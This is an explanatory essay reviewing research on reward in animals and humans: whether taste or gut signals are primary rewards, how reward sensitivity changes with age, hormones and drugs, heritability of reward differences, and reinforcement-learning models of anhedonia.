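A test with salt supports the idea that a lever press is different from a cue. In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas trained some rats to press a lever for salt water while plain water was free, and others to press for plain water while salt water was free. When the experimenters made the rats short of sodium, both groups pressed equally often. The need for salt seems to have excited the rats in a place where they had tasted it, without making them choose the action that produced it.

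Timing may not explain everything. The flap may have smelled of food, and animals can also learn from ordinary experience. Rats that learned to press a lever for sugar water while hungry usually don't favor that lever when they become thirsty, unless they have drunk sugar water while thirsty before. If the sugar water is weaker, they favor the lever immediately. Dickinson and Balleine suggest this is because weaker sugar water tastes enough like plain water, which every rat has drunk when thirsty.

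### Taste and the gut

When a rat drinks sugar water, it tastes the sugar at once, but its gut detects the sugar later. Researchers usually treat the taste as the reward. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* that the primary reward is the later signal, which the body generates during digestion without people consciously noticing it. "Interoceptive" refers to sensing the body's internal state. On this view, earlier signals such as taste are secondary or proxy rewards. They help an animal learn and plan ahead, but they can't sustain a behavior for long by themselves.

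If this is right, then even in the textbook experiments by Schultz and colleagues, the juice that monkeys received as a reward mainly predicted sugar in the gut, much as the light predicted the juice.

*In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) sets out much of the evidence for such rewards. Sensors in the upper intestine detect nutrients, and others in the vein that leads to the liver detect the use of energy. Their signals travel along the vagus and spinal nerves to the brain, where they cause the release of dopamine. In a 2008 experiment, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that food can be rewarding even without signals from taste receptors. *Rethinking Appetite*, a first-person account of a 2018 study, describes animals that learned to stimulate the nerve pathway from their own gut. Nutrients delivered straight into the intestine also reinforced behavior.

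In people, these signals can increase how much of a flavor someone eats, and how strongly the brain responds to it, whether or not the person comes to like it more. Sung and Small also note that in the studies that found people overeat ultraprocessed foods, participants did not rate those foods as more pleasant than other food. This is good evidence that a food can be more rewarding without people consciously liking it more. It is weaker evidence about taste, because a taste could drive learning without conscious liking increasing.

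Sung and Small conclude that signals from the gut are "both necessary and sufficient" to sustain food reward. This conclusion is hard to extend to water, because water delivered straight to the stomach did not teach the thirsty birds to peck. Keramati and Gutkin also mention cases in which food delivered to the stomach was not rewarding. The results might depend on what the experimenters delivered, where in the gut it arrived, or how long it took to have an effect. The evidence that gut signals sustain reward is therefore stronger for sugar and fat than for food and drink in general.

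Dopamine studies don't settle whether taste is itself a reward. In a mouse study described by Inverse, dopamine neurons responded when sugar reached the gut, but more when the mice licked it. Neuroscience News' *Your Brain Rewards You Twice Per Meal* (2018) describes a brain-imaging study in which people had one dopamine response when they tasted food and another after they swallowed it. The early response could mean that taste is a reward, but a learned prediction of nutrients would also produce an early response, as the light did in the monkeys.

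### Sweetness before the first meal

Newborns provide the best evidence that taste is more than a learned sign of nutrition. In the 1970s, Jacob Steiner put drops of flavored liquid in the mouths of babies who had not yet been fed. The babies licked and sucked at sweet liquids and gaped at bitter ones. Babies born without most of the cortex reacted the same way, which suggests that the brainstem produces these reactions.

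In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls similarly argues that taste is a primary, unlearned reward, and that what happens after eating can change its value later in life. He points out that very young rat pups react differently to different tastes, including some they have had no chance to learn about.

A baby who has never digested a meal can't have learned from digestion that sweet milk contains energy. Fetuses swallow amniotic fluid, so they might learn something about sweetness before birth, but this would not easily explain why newborns reject bitterness. The claim that flavors are only conditioned reinforcers therefore looks wrong, at least for sweetness and bitterness. It is much more plausible for the flavor of strawberries or coffee, which depends heavily on smell.

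However, a baby's facial reaction to a taste doesn't prove that the taste acts as a reward. The reaction might be only a reflex that helps the baby swallow good things and spit out bad ones. And if sweetness does affect learning from birth, it could be a reward in itself, or babies could inherit a high starting estimate of its value, which later signals from the gut then confirm or correct.

A sweetener with no calories could test whether sweetness is an innate reward or an inherited estimate of the nutrients to come. With repeated tastes that bring no nutrients, the sweetener's appeal should fade if it depends on an estimate but last if sweetness is an innate reward. Long unrewarded practice could similarly test why rats work for a light.

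The rats kept choosing saccharin, which has no calories, over cocaine, but this does not establish that sweetness is a reward in itself. They probably chose out of habit, and other food could have maintained the link between sweetness and calories. A proper test would need animals that had never had a sweet food with calories, which would be difficult in mammals because milk contains sugar.

Butlin's definition covers both an innate reward and an inherited estimate, because a baby with the estimate also has an unlearned disposition to treat sweetness as good when learning, until experience changes it. But experience could remove an inherited estimate completely, whereas an innate reward would go on influencing what the person learns.

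### How much of the list remains

In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, Rolls suggests that there may be about 100 primary reinforcers, each specified by different genes. The list includes sweet tastes for an animal short of energy, salty tastes for one short of salt, and umami, which indicates protein. It also includes bitter tastes as punishers, because they may indicate poison.

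If Weber and colleagues are right, the innate reward function is smaller than this list suggests and depends more on signals from inside the body. A few signals about energy, nutrients and water could replace many of the entries for food, and people would learn to connect tastes, smells and sights with those signals. "Food" on the list would then only be shorthand for whatever produces the right signals after a meal.

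Rolls already accepts something like this for vitamins. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that evolution did not need to make every useful flavor rewarding, because an animal short of a vitamin will be in a better state some time after eating a food that contains it, and can learn to seek out that food's flavor.

Salt is harder to explain this way, because the rats approached the lever before they had ever recovered from a shortage. They may have had an innate link between the taste of salt and the need for sodium. Or perhaps only the drive for sodium was innate, and they had learned while healthy that salty things provide it. But if healthy animals learn what each taste provides, an animal short of a vitamin should also know at once which flavor to look for. On Rolls's account, it has to find out by eating. This favors an innate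 link for salt.

The argument also applies mainly to eating and drinking. A burned finger hurts immediately, and the pain doesn't seem to stand in for a later signal from the gut. Company and novelty have no obvious set point, though a theorist could propose one. Even for food, sensors in the intestine detect particular nutrients rather than a meal's overall benefit to the animal, so evolution still had to determine which nutrients they respond to.

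## Change in reward from infancy to old age

Sex is rewarding to most adults but not to young children. People who had no interest in babies often find their own fascinating, and many adults love foods they spat out as toddlers. If what rewards a person changes this much, it seems odd to call their reward function innate.

If "innate" means "not learned", a change in reward counts against the claim that all rewards are innate only if the change is learned. In maturation, the body changes on its own timetable, as when hormones rise at puberty. Sometimes an experience triggers maturation or affects its timing without supplying any of its content. Carruthers, for example, mentions evidence that the lack of a father in the home affects the age at which a girl has her first period, though his absence contains no information about what puberty involves. In learning, the content comes from the experience,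 so a different experience would have led to a different reward.

### Adolescents in brain scanners

Much of the human evidence on maturation comes from brain scans of teenagers trying to win small rewards. The scanner measures blood oxygen, a rough guide to how active each part of the brain is. Researchers look mainly at the ventral striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons and includes the nucleus accumbens.

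A popular hypothesis is that the ventral striatum's response to reward peaks in adolescence, which would help explain why teenagers take risks. In *Contributions of reward sensitivity to ventral striatum activity across adolescence*, Schreuders, Braams and colleagues (2018) scanned people aged 8 to 29 up to three times, two years apart, and found this peak in the resulting 693 scans.

*Characterizing reward system neural trajectories from adolescence to young adulthood* (Cao, Ottino-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,304 scans at age 14 with 1,241 at age 19; 787 people were scanned at both ages. In the task, a cue showed whether a quick button press could win a large reward, a small one or nothing. The 19-year-olds had a weaker response in the ventral striatum than the 14-year-olds, and a stronger one in parts of the frontal cortex, while they waited for a chance at the large reward.

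This fits a decline after adolescence, but the prize had also changed. The 14-year-olds got an M&M for every five points, while the 19-year-olds expected to exchange their points for money. The weaker response at 19 could mean that reward in general mattered less to them, or only that a few euros excited them less than chocolate excites a 14-year-old.

If puberty causes the peak, the response should depend on how far puberty has progressed. Barendse, Swartz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sex and pubertal variation in reward-related behavior and neural activation*, using 15,844 observations of American children aged 9 to 13 and hypotheses published in advance. They found no link between the stage of puberty, testosterone or two other hormones and the brain's response to reward, although they had expected children with more testosterone to have a stronger response in the striatum.

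The children's earnings on the task were harder to interpret. They rose by $0.56 for each further stage of puberty, but they also rose with age. When age was controlled for, children who were further into puberty earned less. Most earlier studies, which were much smaller, had linked testosterone to a stronger response in the striatum. Barendse and colleagues suggest that journals may have favored positive results, or that the link appears only later in adolescence.

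Other studies differ on the basic shape of the curve. *A brief child-friendly reward task reliably activates the ventral striatum* reports that the response in one sample of young people fell until mid-adolescence and then rose, the opposite of a peak. When the analysis included only those aged 10 to 18, the response simply rose with age. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* lists an experiment in which 27 adolescents responded less to the size of a reward than 51 young adults did.

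Even where age has an effect, it can be very small. *Neural responses to reward valence and magnitude from pre- to early adolescence* followed 1,470 children for two years. On a scale where 1 would mean explaining all the variation, the passage of time had effect sizes of 0.002 to 0.02, compared with 0.06 to 0.30 for what was at stake on a given trial.

There is fairly good evidence that teenagers respond more strongly to reward than adults do, including a meta-analysis cited by Barendse and colleagues, but only weak evidence that puberty is the cause.

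### Hormones and later life

Most of these tasks use money as the reward, and money is a conditioned reinforcer. The brain's response to it may change because money has come to mean something different to a person, such as when a teenager starts paying for their own clothes. Food, company and sex would be better tests of whether an innate reward has changed. Barendse and colleagues cite evidence that rats become more sensitive to food rewards during puberty, and animal research suggesting that the hormone estradiol matters mainly for sexual and social rewards.

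Researchers can also give people hormones, which separates the effects of the hormones from the effects of the years of experience that normally come with them. Young women who received testosterone had more activity in the ventral striatum while they waited for a reward. In a small study of women in menopause, estradiol and progesterone together strengthened the striatum's response to an expected reward. If these results replicate, hormones continue to adjust the response to reward long after puberty, and some of the changes that come with age are reversible.

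Old age is harder to study, because the senses, the body and a person's circumstances all change at once. An 80-year-old who has lost interest in food may have a weaker sense of smell, so that the same meal provides less input to an unchanged reward function.

Older people also have less time left to benefit from what they learn. Suppose that learning Italian reduces someone's reward by 5 units now and adds 1 unit a year afterwards. Ignoring discounting, the net reward is 25 for someone who expects to live another 30 years and −1 for someone who expects to live another four. The second person may enjoy speaking Italian just as much. A study that found older people less eager to learn languages or make new friends would therefore be weak evidence about their reward functions.

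### Company and young mice

Mice provide a much clearer case of a social reward that depends on age. Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, tested more than 300 male mice at 14 ages, from weaning at 21 days to adulthood at 112 days. They first measured how long each mouse spent on each of two kinds of bedding. The mouse then lived with other mice on one kind for 24 hours and alone on the other for 24 hours. Finally, it chose between the two again.

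Young mice came to prefer bedding they had shared with other mice. This preference was strongest at 42 days, around sexual maturity, and was gone by 98 days. The older mice could still learn about places. When a separate group of 98-day-old mice received cocaine in one place, they came to prefer that place as strongly as 42-day-old mice did.

Nardou and colleagues traced the change to oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain. Oxytocin weakens certain connections in the nucleus accumbens, and this effect was smaller in 90-day-old mice than in 40-day-old mice. A single dose of the drug MDMA restored both the effect and the preference for shared bedding in adults, but not if the mice were alone when they received it. The preference could still form two weeks after the dose, but not after four. Stimulating the fibers that release oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens also restored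 the preference. In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) got similar results with psilocybin, LSD, ketamine and ibogaine.

A critical period is a stage of development when the nervous system is especially sensitive to particular experiences. Its timing seems to depend on maturation, though the older mice had presumably also spent more time with other mice, and that experience could have helped to close it. Maturation therefore affects how readily the mice learn from company, but they still have to learn during the period which bedding goes with company.

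The experiment measures how much a mouse has come to value the bedding, so it doesn't show whether adult mice find company less rewarding or only learn less from it. It also doesn't show how far the result applies to humans, who still make friends as adults.

### New parents

The start of parental motivation is a plausible case of triggered maturation. According to *Oxytocin and Major Depressive Disorder*, a mother's brain produces more oxytocin around birth and releases it in response to birth and suckling. Oxytocin supports maternal behavior, and in one brain-imaging study of lactating rats, suckling increased activity in several reward areas. Birth and suckling could trigger parental motivation without teaching the mother what is good about babies.

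The imaging result is weak evidence on its own, because activity in a reward area doesn't show that a mother would work to be with her young. It is also unclear whether oxytocin itself is rewarding. Rats given it under the skin came to prefer the place where they received it, but a later study that put it directly into the brains of mice did not find this preference.

Learning must also play a part, since a mother has to learn which baby is hers. The trigger could make babies in general more rewarding, and learning could then attach her to one of them. Adoptive parents become devoted to their children without pregnancy or birth. Perhaps caring for a child triggers a similar change in them, or they learn to value the child as they would a friend. To separate the triggered change from learning, researchers could give the hormones of new motherhood to animals that have never met a newborn and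 test whether they will work to reach one before any contact with it.

### Chili and drugs

Carruthers describes the dislike of chili as an initial setting that people can learn to overcome. This could happen in two ways without their innate rewards changing. Repeated exposure may numb the mouth, so that the same chili burns less. Or the burn may stay unpleasant, but the rest of the meal outweighs it. For example, if the burn has a reward of −0.3 and the rest of a curry has a reward of 1, the total is 0.7, so the eater will learn to like the curry.

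But this eater would like the same curry even more without chili, and many people add chili to food that has none. Numbness can't explain why they add it either, because it can only bring the burn's reward closer to 0. The burn must bring them something good. It may produce an innate reward, such as the thrill of a danger that turns out to be harmless, or the admiration of friends. Or learning may have made the burn rewarding in itself. Someone who still adds chili after years of eating alone isn't doing it for admiration, but the thrill is harder to rule out.

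Drugs change reward in a different way. Rigoli refers to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, which distinguishes "wanting" something, the motivation to get it, from "liking" it, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but repeated drug use can separate them, so that a person in the late stages of addiction craves a drug that gives little pleasure. Rigoli treats wanting as what matters for the reward function, because it drives decisions.

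By Butlin's definition, a larger reward signal from the drug would mean that the person's reward function had changed. But if the signal is the same and the brain strengthens the pull of everything that predicts the drug, only the effect of learned values has changed. In the formula that Robinson and Berridge used for the salt experiment, this would be a lasting increase in κ, which boosts a remembered reward without changing the memory.

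Drug use may also affect responses to other rewards. *The association between cannabis use and brain reward anticipation* compared 46 cannabis users with 50 other people over 12 months. The ventral striatum's response to a chance of winning money fell in the users relative to the others. This effect did not differ between teenagers and adults in their late twenties. The study can't show that cannabis caused the fall, and once again the reward was money.

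Rigoli thinks experience can greatly change the strength of any innate reward but is unlikely to remove it. This seems reasonable for food or pain, but chili is a harder case because its reward may have changed from negative to positive.

### Reward, learning rate, expectation or control

If a 15-year-old chooses a risky prize more often than a 25-year-old, the prize may be more rewarding to the teenager, but there are other explanations.

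Teenagers may learn faster than adults from each win. *Functional connectivity between the nucleus accumbens and amygdala underlies avoidance learning* cites evidence that adolescents have higher learning rates. Teenagers may also have less self-control, which *Behavioral Control and Reward Sensitivity in Adolescents' Risk Taking Behavior* considers alongside sensitivity to reward. In *Longitudinal development of the anterior insula-nucleus accumbens white matter pathway through adolescence*, how the connection between those two regions developed predicted how much risk people took as young adults. Van Duijvenvoorde (2015) points out that some experiments can't separate the appeal of the reward from the appeal of the risk.

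Expectations make the brain scans harder to interpret, because dopamine neurons respond to prediction errors, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If a prize is worth 1 to both a teenager and an adult, but the teenager expected 0.2 and the adult 0.7, their prediction errors are 0.8 and 0.3. The teenager's brain may then respond more strongly even though the prize is worth the same to both.

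Social behavior raises a similar problem. Spaans, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal neural and behavioral trajectories of charity contributions across adolescence*, tested people aged 10 to 22 once a year for three years, with 160 to 175 participants each time. Both their donations to charity and their ability to take other people's point of view increased with age. Older participants may have given more because helping had become more rewarding, or because they better understood what their money would do.

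Scans are also unreliable for tracking changes in one person. *Relevance of Probabilistic Reversal Learning for Adolescent Drinking Trajectories* checked whether adolescents' brain signals during a learning task were consistent from one measurement to the next. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, only one brain area scored above 0.2, and the striatum scored very low. An apparent change in one teenager's striatum may therefore be mostly noise, though averages over hundreds of people can still be informative.

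With enough data, a mathematical model of learning can distinguish between some of these explanations. The table compares three learners that start with no expectations and learn by the temporal-difference rule. The standard learner has a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. One of the others has half the reward, and the other has half the learning rate.

| Trials | Learned value, standard learner | Half the reward | Half the learning rate |
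|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.205 | 0.226 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.497 | 0.923 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.994 |

After five trials, a learner with half the reward looks almost the same as one with half the learning rate, but after a hundred, the learner with half the reward values the outcome only half as much as the other. The adult mice had only a day in company before the test, so either a smaller reward or slower learning could explain their behavior. If they only learn more slowly, many more days on the shared bedding should restore the preference.

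Researchers who study people usually fit such a model to every choice in a long experiment and compare the results across ages. *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex* (Wittmann, Scheuplein and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of learning in this way, and finds that they develop differently during adolescence. In local learning, people credit a reward to the choice that produced it. In global learning, the overall level of recent rewards affects how people value their options. How people connect rewards with choices therefore changes with age, which can change their behavior even if the rewards themselves stay the same.

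Even in a fitted model, someone who gets larger rewards can look much like someone who gets ordinary rewards but chooses more consistently. This problem also affects comparisons between people of the same age.

### Age as an input

Someone who thinks that all rewards are innate can accept that rewards mature and still say that the reward function never changes. The reward for food depends on hunger, so the function already takes the state of the body as an input. It could take age as well:

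r = R(stimulus, bodily state, age)

R could give sex a reward of 0 at age 5 and 1 at age 25 and still be the same function, just as a tax code that gives a larger allowance to people over 65 doesn't change when someone turns 65.

This reply is fair, but only if the defender limits what else can be an input. If a person's whole learning history could also be an input, even a love of the Detroit Lions would count as innate, because every learned value follows from a person's history by some fixed rule. No experiment could then count against the view.

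The claim can be saved by excluding learning history from the inputs. Two people with the same genes, at the same age and in the same bodily state, would then have to get the same reward from the same stimulus, whatever they had learned. This version rules out many possible outcomes, so it could be false. But learning can still enter through each of the three remaining inputs.

People gain experience as they age. A 70-year-old has eaten about 70,000 more meals than a five-year-old, so a rule that refers to age in years may describe the effects of those meals instead. "Age" therefore has to mean a stage of biological development that researchers can measure separately. The study by Barendse and colleagues shows how hard this is, since the link between puberty and earnings reversed once they took age into account.

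Learning could affect the reward function even more easily through the state of the body, because the body includes the connections between brain cells, where people store what they learn. The input therefore has to be limited to a few general signals, such as hormones and the levels of salt and sugar in the blood. These can't hold much information. Three hormones with ten distinguishable levels each have 1,000 possible combinations, whereas if learning could make any subset of 100 neutral things rewarding, there would be more than 10³⁰ possibilities. A few hormones can make company more or less rewarding, but they can't record that someone loves one football team and doesn't care about the rest.

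If Byrnes is right that learning Finnish changes which compliments produce a reward signal, the "stimulus" must also be limited to the signal that reaches the innate circuit after learned predictors have processed the input. The function is then innate, but we can no longer tell from it which events in the world a person will find rewarding.

With these limits, the changes of puberty are consistent with an unchanging reward function, and so would be a change that birth triggers through hormones. Lasting changes from drugs are not, because they persist after the drug has left the body and aren't part of any general signal. It is simpler to treat them as unlearned changes in the function itself.

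Chili could provide a counterexample. Suppose one identical twin has eaten chili for years and now finds the burn itself rewarding, while the other hates it. If researchers could rule out numbness, other rewards such as the thrill, and a merely learned value as explanations, R would need learning history as an input.

### Variables and weights

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, the 2026 preprint that divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, suggests how innate drives could change without learning. It proposes that the steering subsystem changes the strength of competing drives in response to triggers such as puberty, body fat and social dominance. It compares this to updating a program's variables rather than training a neural network's weights.

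A simple version of the idea would be

r = w₁ × food + w₂ × company + w₃ × sex

Here each w is one number that sets the strength of a drive. Puberty might raise w₃ from 0 to 1 without any examples to learn from, because genes would already have specified the rule. A neural network may have millions of weights, which training adjusts gradually in response to errors. It can therefore learn things nobody anticipated, such as a particular person's concept of a spider.

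This comparison gives a physical basis for the limit on bodily inputs. A few such variables could make a person hungrier or more sociable, but they could not store a new reward for each thing the person came across. The preprint gives examples of triggers, but it does not test the idea against the alternative that learning changes the drives.

The mouse experiments fit only in part. Oxytocin's action changes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, which the preprint assigns to the learning subsystem. The change also affects how easily connections there weaken, which is more like changing the learning rate than changing the reward for company. A variable that changes with age may therefore belong to the learning process instead of the reward function.

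One way to tell a variable from a trained weight is to remove whatever changed it. A variable should return to its old setting without further learning, while a trained weight should stay where it is until new experience corrects it. After MDMA, the critical period in adult mice closed again within four weeks, without the mice being trained to ignore company. This suggests that the drug had temporarily changed a variable. Researchers could run the same test on the women in menopause who took hormones by scanning them again after they stopped. They could also test whether babies become less appealing to parents once the hormones of early parenthood have subsided, and whether the parents' own child keeps its appeal.

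## Differences between people in reward sensitivity

Some people look forward to a party for days, and others dread it. Differences like this don't by themselves count against innate reward functions, because an innate trait need not be universal. For example, the same party could produce a smaller reward signal in one person than in another, or one of them could have had worse experiences at past parties. People often cite heritability to decide between such explanations, but it is less conclusive than they tend to think.

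### Heritability and innateness

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic variation. In *Heritability*, Byrnes suggests imagining that everyone had the same DNA. Eye color would vary much less, height somewhat less, and native language just as much as now. Eye color therefore has high heritability, height has medium heritability, and native language has zero.

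An innate trait can have low heritability. Genes give nearly everyone two arms, and most of the exceptions probably come from accidents. A trait can also be heritable without being innate. Divorce is heritable, presumably because genes affect personality and looks. The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter gives the example of mobile phone use, which is more similar in identical twins than in fraternal twins, although phones are too new for anyone to have genes for using them.

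The heritability of a liking doesn't show whether it is innate. An innate liking for sweetness would have zero heritability if all babies had it equally. Love of a football team is learned, but it could be heritable if genes make some people enjoy crowds more than others.

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If I is the correlation between identical twins and F the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are:

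heritability = 2(I − F)

shared family environment = 2F − I

everything else = 1 − I

Suppose I is 0.5 and F is 0.25. Heritability is then 50%, growing up in the same family contributes nothing, and everything else, including measurement error, accounts for the other 50%. Studies of adults in rich countries typically find results close to this.

The formulas assume that the effects of genes add up. If a trait depends on combinations of genes, fraternal twins will be less alike than the formulas imply, because they share only about a quarter of the relevant pairs of genes. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between identical twins (I) and 0.15 between fraternal twins (F), the formulas give a heritability of 70% and a family effect of −20%, which is impossible. Byrnes thinks that these combinations matter a lot for personality.

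Genes can also affect a trait by influencing how other people treat someone. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that neglects and bullies red-haired children. Genes for red hair would then be associated with low IQ scores, and a twin study would correctly show that the low scores were heritable.

### Twins and personality

A 2015 meta-analysis by Tinca Polderman and colleagues covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 49%. The main personality traits are about 40% heritable. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller interprets these traits as differences in what people find rewarding. On this view, extraverts get more reward from company, and people who score high on openness get more from new experiences.

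The twin data don't establish that people differ innately in reward sensitivity, though this is plausible. Someone may avoid parties because company gives them little reward, because loud noise bothers them, or because they are bad at small talk and parties have gone badly for them. Genes could be responsible in all three cases, and the twin correlations could be identical.

### A bitter taste that some people miss

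In a few cases, researchers know much more about what the genes do. In the early 1930s, the chemist Arthur Fox spilled a powder called PTC. A colleague complained that the dust tasted bitter, but Fox could taste nothing. In 2003, Un-kyung Kim and colleagues found that variants of a single taste receptor gene account for 55% to 85% of the variation in people's sensitivity to PTC.

The gene changes the signal that leaves the tongue. Let s be the strength of the bitter signal and w the weight that the brain gives to bitterness:

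r = w × s

If w is −1 for everyone, a person with a tongue signal of 0.8 gets a reward of −0.8, and a person with a signal of 0.1 gets −0.1. These two people have different reward functions if the function's input is the chemical in the mouth, but they may have the same one if its input is the signal from the tongue.

Researchers could use quinine, which tastes bitter through other receptors, to test whether people who can't taste PTC also differ in w, the weight they give bitterness. If they dislike quinine as much as everyone else does, their w is probably the same.

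### Rats that go to the lever and rats that go to the food

Some inherited differences may lie in learning instead. In one common experiment, a lever slides out of the wall of a rat's cage and food then drops into a cup, whatever the rat does. Rats known as sign-trackers and goal-trackers both learn that the lever predicts food, but sign-trackers run to the lever as if it were itself a kind of reward, while goal-trackers go to the cup and wait.

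Shelly Flagel and colleagues reported in 2011 that these rats also differ in their dopamine release. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* summarizes the measurements from six training sessions. In sign-trackers, dopamine release in response to the lever grew and release in response to the food shrank, as the prediction-error theory predicts. In goal-trackers, both stayed fairly stable. The same contrast appeared in ordinary rats and in rats from two selectively bred lines, which suggests that genes contribute to it.

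If dopamine carried only prediction errors, the dopamine response should have shifted from the food to the lever in both kinds of rat. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) takes the difference as support for the theory that dopamine makes a cue attractive, apart from any learning about what the cue predicts. According to *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus*, rats need dopamine in the nucleus accumbens to learn to approach the lever, but not the cup. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* complicates this, because blocking one type of dopamine receptor (D1) impaired both kinds of learning. Blocking another type (D2) impaired only learning to approach the lever.

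Sign-trackers and goal-trackers differ most clearly in how attractive the cue becomes to them. These results don't show that the two groups get different amounts of reward from food. An inherited difference in the attractiveness of cues could make one person much more tempted than another by the sight of a bar, even if both enjoyed the drink equally.

The rats also matter to the dispute over acquired rewards. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* cites several studies in which sign-trackers were slower than goal-trackers to lose interest when the food stopped coming or lost its appeal, though a later study disputes this. If only some animals turn cues into lasting rewards, averaging across all of them would hide the difference. Researchers studying whether a light has become rewarding in itself should therefore test sign-trackers and goal-trackers separately.

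### Growing up with little warmth

Early experience may also affect how people respond to reward. *Adolescent behavioral and neural reward sensitivity* (2016) examined 443 young people from 261 families, 178 of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Among carriers of one variant of a dopamine receptor gene, the striatum's response to the prospect of winning money was strongest in those whose mothers had shown little warmth and weakest in those whose mothers had been very warm.

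This is weak evidence. The study looked at three genes, two features of the social environment, and both behavior and brain activity. With twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no correction, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. Studies of a few candidate genes have also replicated poorly. Having a cool mother is a much milder misfortune than abuse or neglect.

If early hardship does change the response to reward, the change might be learned. A child will learn to value a promised treat at 40% of its full value if adults keep only 40% of their promises, and at 90% if they keep 90%. A brain scan taken while people wait for a reward would pick up this difference even if the reward itself were equally rewarding to everyone.

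Childhood hardship might alter the reward circuits through stress hormones as the brain grows. That change would be unlearned, because the experience would supply no content. Genes could also produce the link between hardship and reward sensitivity, even if hardship had no effect on reward, because parents pass on genes as well as providing a home. A child's temperament can also affect how the parents behave. Byrnes gives a made-up example in which genes make a child strong-willed and the parents respond with less affection.

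One useful test would be to give people rewards without warning. A child with low expectations should respond at least as strongly as other children, but a child whose reward circuits have changed should respond less strongly.

### Reward scale and consistency of choice

Researchers who want to compare people's rewards have to infer them from choices, and people don't always choose the better option. Models of learning usually handle this with a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

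P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ρr_A − ρr_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards on offer, and ρ (rho) is the person's reward scale, which measures how much a given payment is worth to them. β (beta) is the inverse temperature, which is how consistently they pick the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random.

Suppose that option A gives a reward of 1 and option B gives 0. Someone with a reward scale of 2 and an inverse temperature of 1 chooses A 88% of the time. So does someone with a reward scale of 1 and an inverse temperature of 2, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of the two numbers.

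Watching the two people learn doesn't help tell them apart. With a learning rate of 0.1, five rewards bring the learned value of A to 0.41 times each person's scale. If B still has a value of 0, both people choose A 69% of the time, and their choice probabilities continue to match on every later trial.

An effort requirement can separate them. Suppose A now requires effort that counts as −1.5 for both Ann and Ben. Carl has the same scale as Ann but finds effort twice as unpleasant.

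| | Reward scale | Inverse temperature | Cost of effort | Chooses A when it is free | Chooses A when it takes effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 88% | 62% |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 88% | 27% |
| Carl | 2 | 1 | 3 | 88% | 27% |

We can now tell Ann from Ben by their choices, but not Ben from Carl. Choices reveal how much someone cares about money relative to effort, but not how much they care about either in absolute terms. This is enough for some purposes, because multiplying all of a person's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best for them.

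### Anhedonia

Researchers have used these models most often to study anhedonia, a loss of pleasure or interest that is one of the main symptoms of depression. An anhedonic person might get less from each reward, or get as much as anyone else but learn less from it.

Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, tried to separate these possibilities with data from 392 sessions in which 313 people did the same task. A cartoon face on a screen had either a short mouth or a slightly longer one for a tenth of a second, and people had to say which they had seen. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one length and only 30% of the time for the other, so anyone who was unsure would do better to guess the length that was rewarded more often.

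A smaller reward scale makes this bias settle at a lower level, and a lower learning rate makes it develop more slowly. Huys and colleagues estimated both from every choice participants made. People with higher anhedonia scores had a smaller reward scale, but their learning rates were no different. A low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, mainly reduced the learning rate rather than the reward scale.

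The result has limits. The estimates of reward scale and learning rate were correlated at −0.41, partly because a change in one can make up for a change in the other. A difference in reward scale explained depression much better than a difference in learning rate did, but there was no strong evidence that either distinguished depressed people from the rest. Huys and colleagues point out that inverse temperature can replace reward scale exactly in their model, so anhedonic people may have chosen less consistently without being any less sensitive to reward. They also cite studies that found no link between anhedonia and how pleasant people found sugar water, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of innate reward.

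Later studies have given mixed results. Pulcu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity*, tested 40 people with current depression, 39 who had recovered and 40 who had never been depressed. The task had varying wins and losses of up to £1. The currently depressed group responded less to both, with no difference in learning rate, but the recovered group responded much like people who had never been depressed. This suggests the change comes and goes with the illness. Among those currently depressed, however, sensitivity was unrelated to how severe their symptoms were.

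*Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression* (2021) found nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. Among depressed people, those with more anhedonia had lower learning rates and higher sensitivity to outcomes.

Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, pooled 27 studies with 3,085 participants. Because the studies used different tasks and models, Pike and Robinson simulated how each participant would have behaved on five standard tasks and fitted the same set of models to the results. A conventional analysis had suggested that patients' inverse temperature was 0.215 standard deviations lower than that of controls. In the simulated data this difference shrank to 0.003, and the clearest remaining difference was that patients learned faster from punishment. However, the method was not very good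 at recovering differences in sensitivity, so it may have missed a real one.

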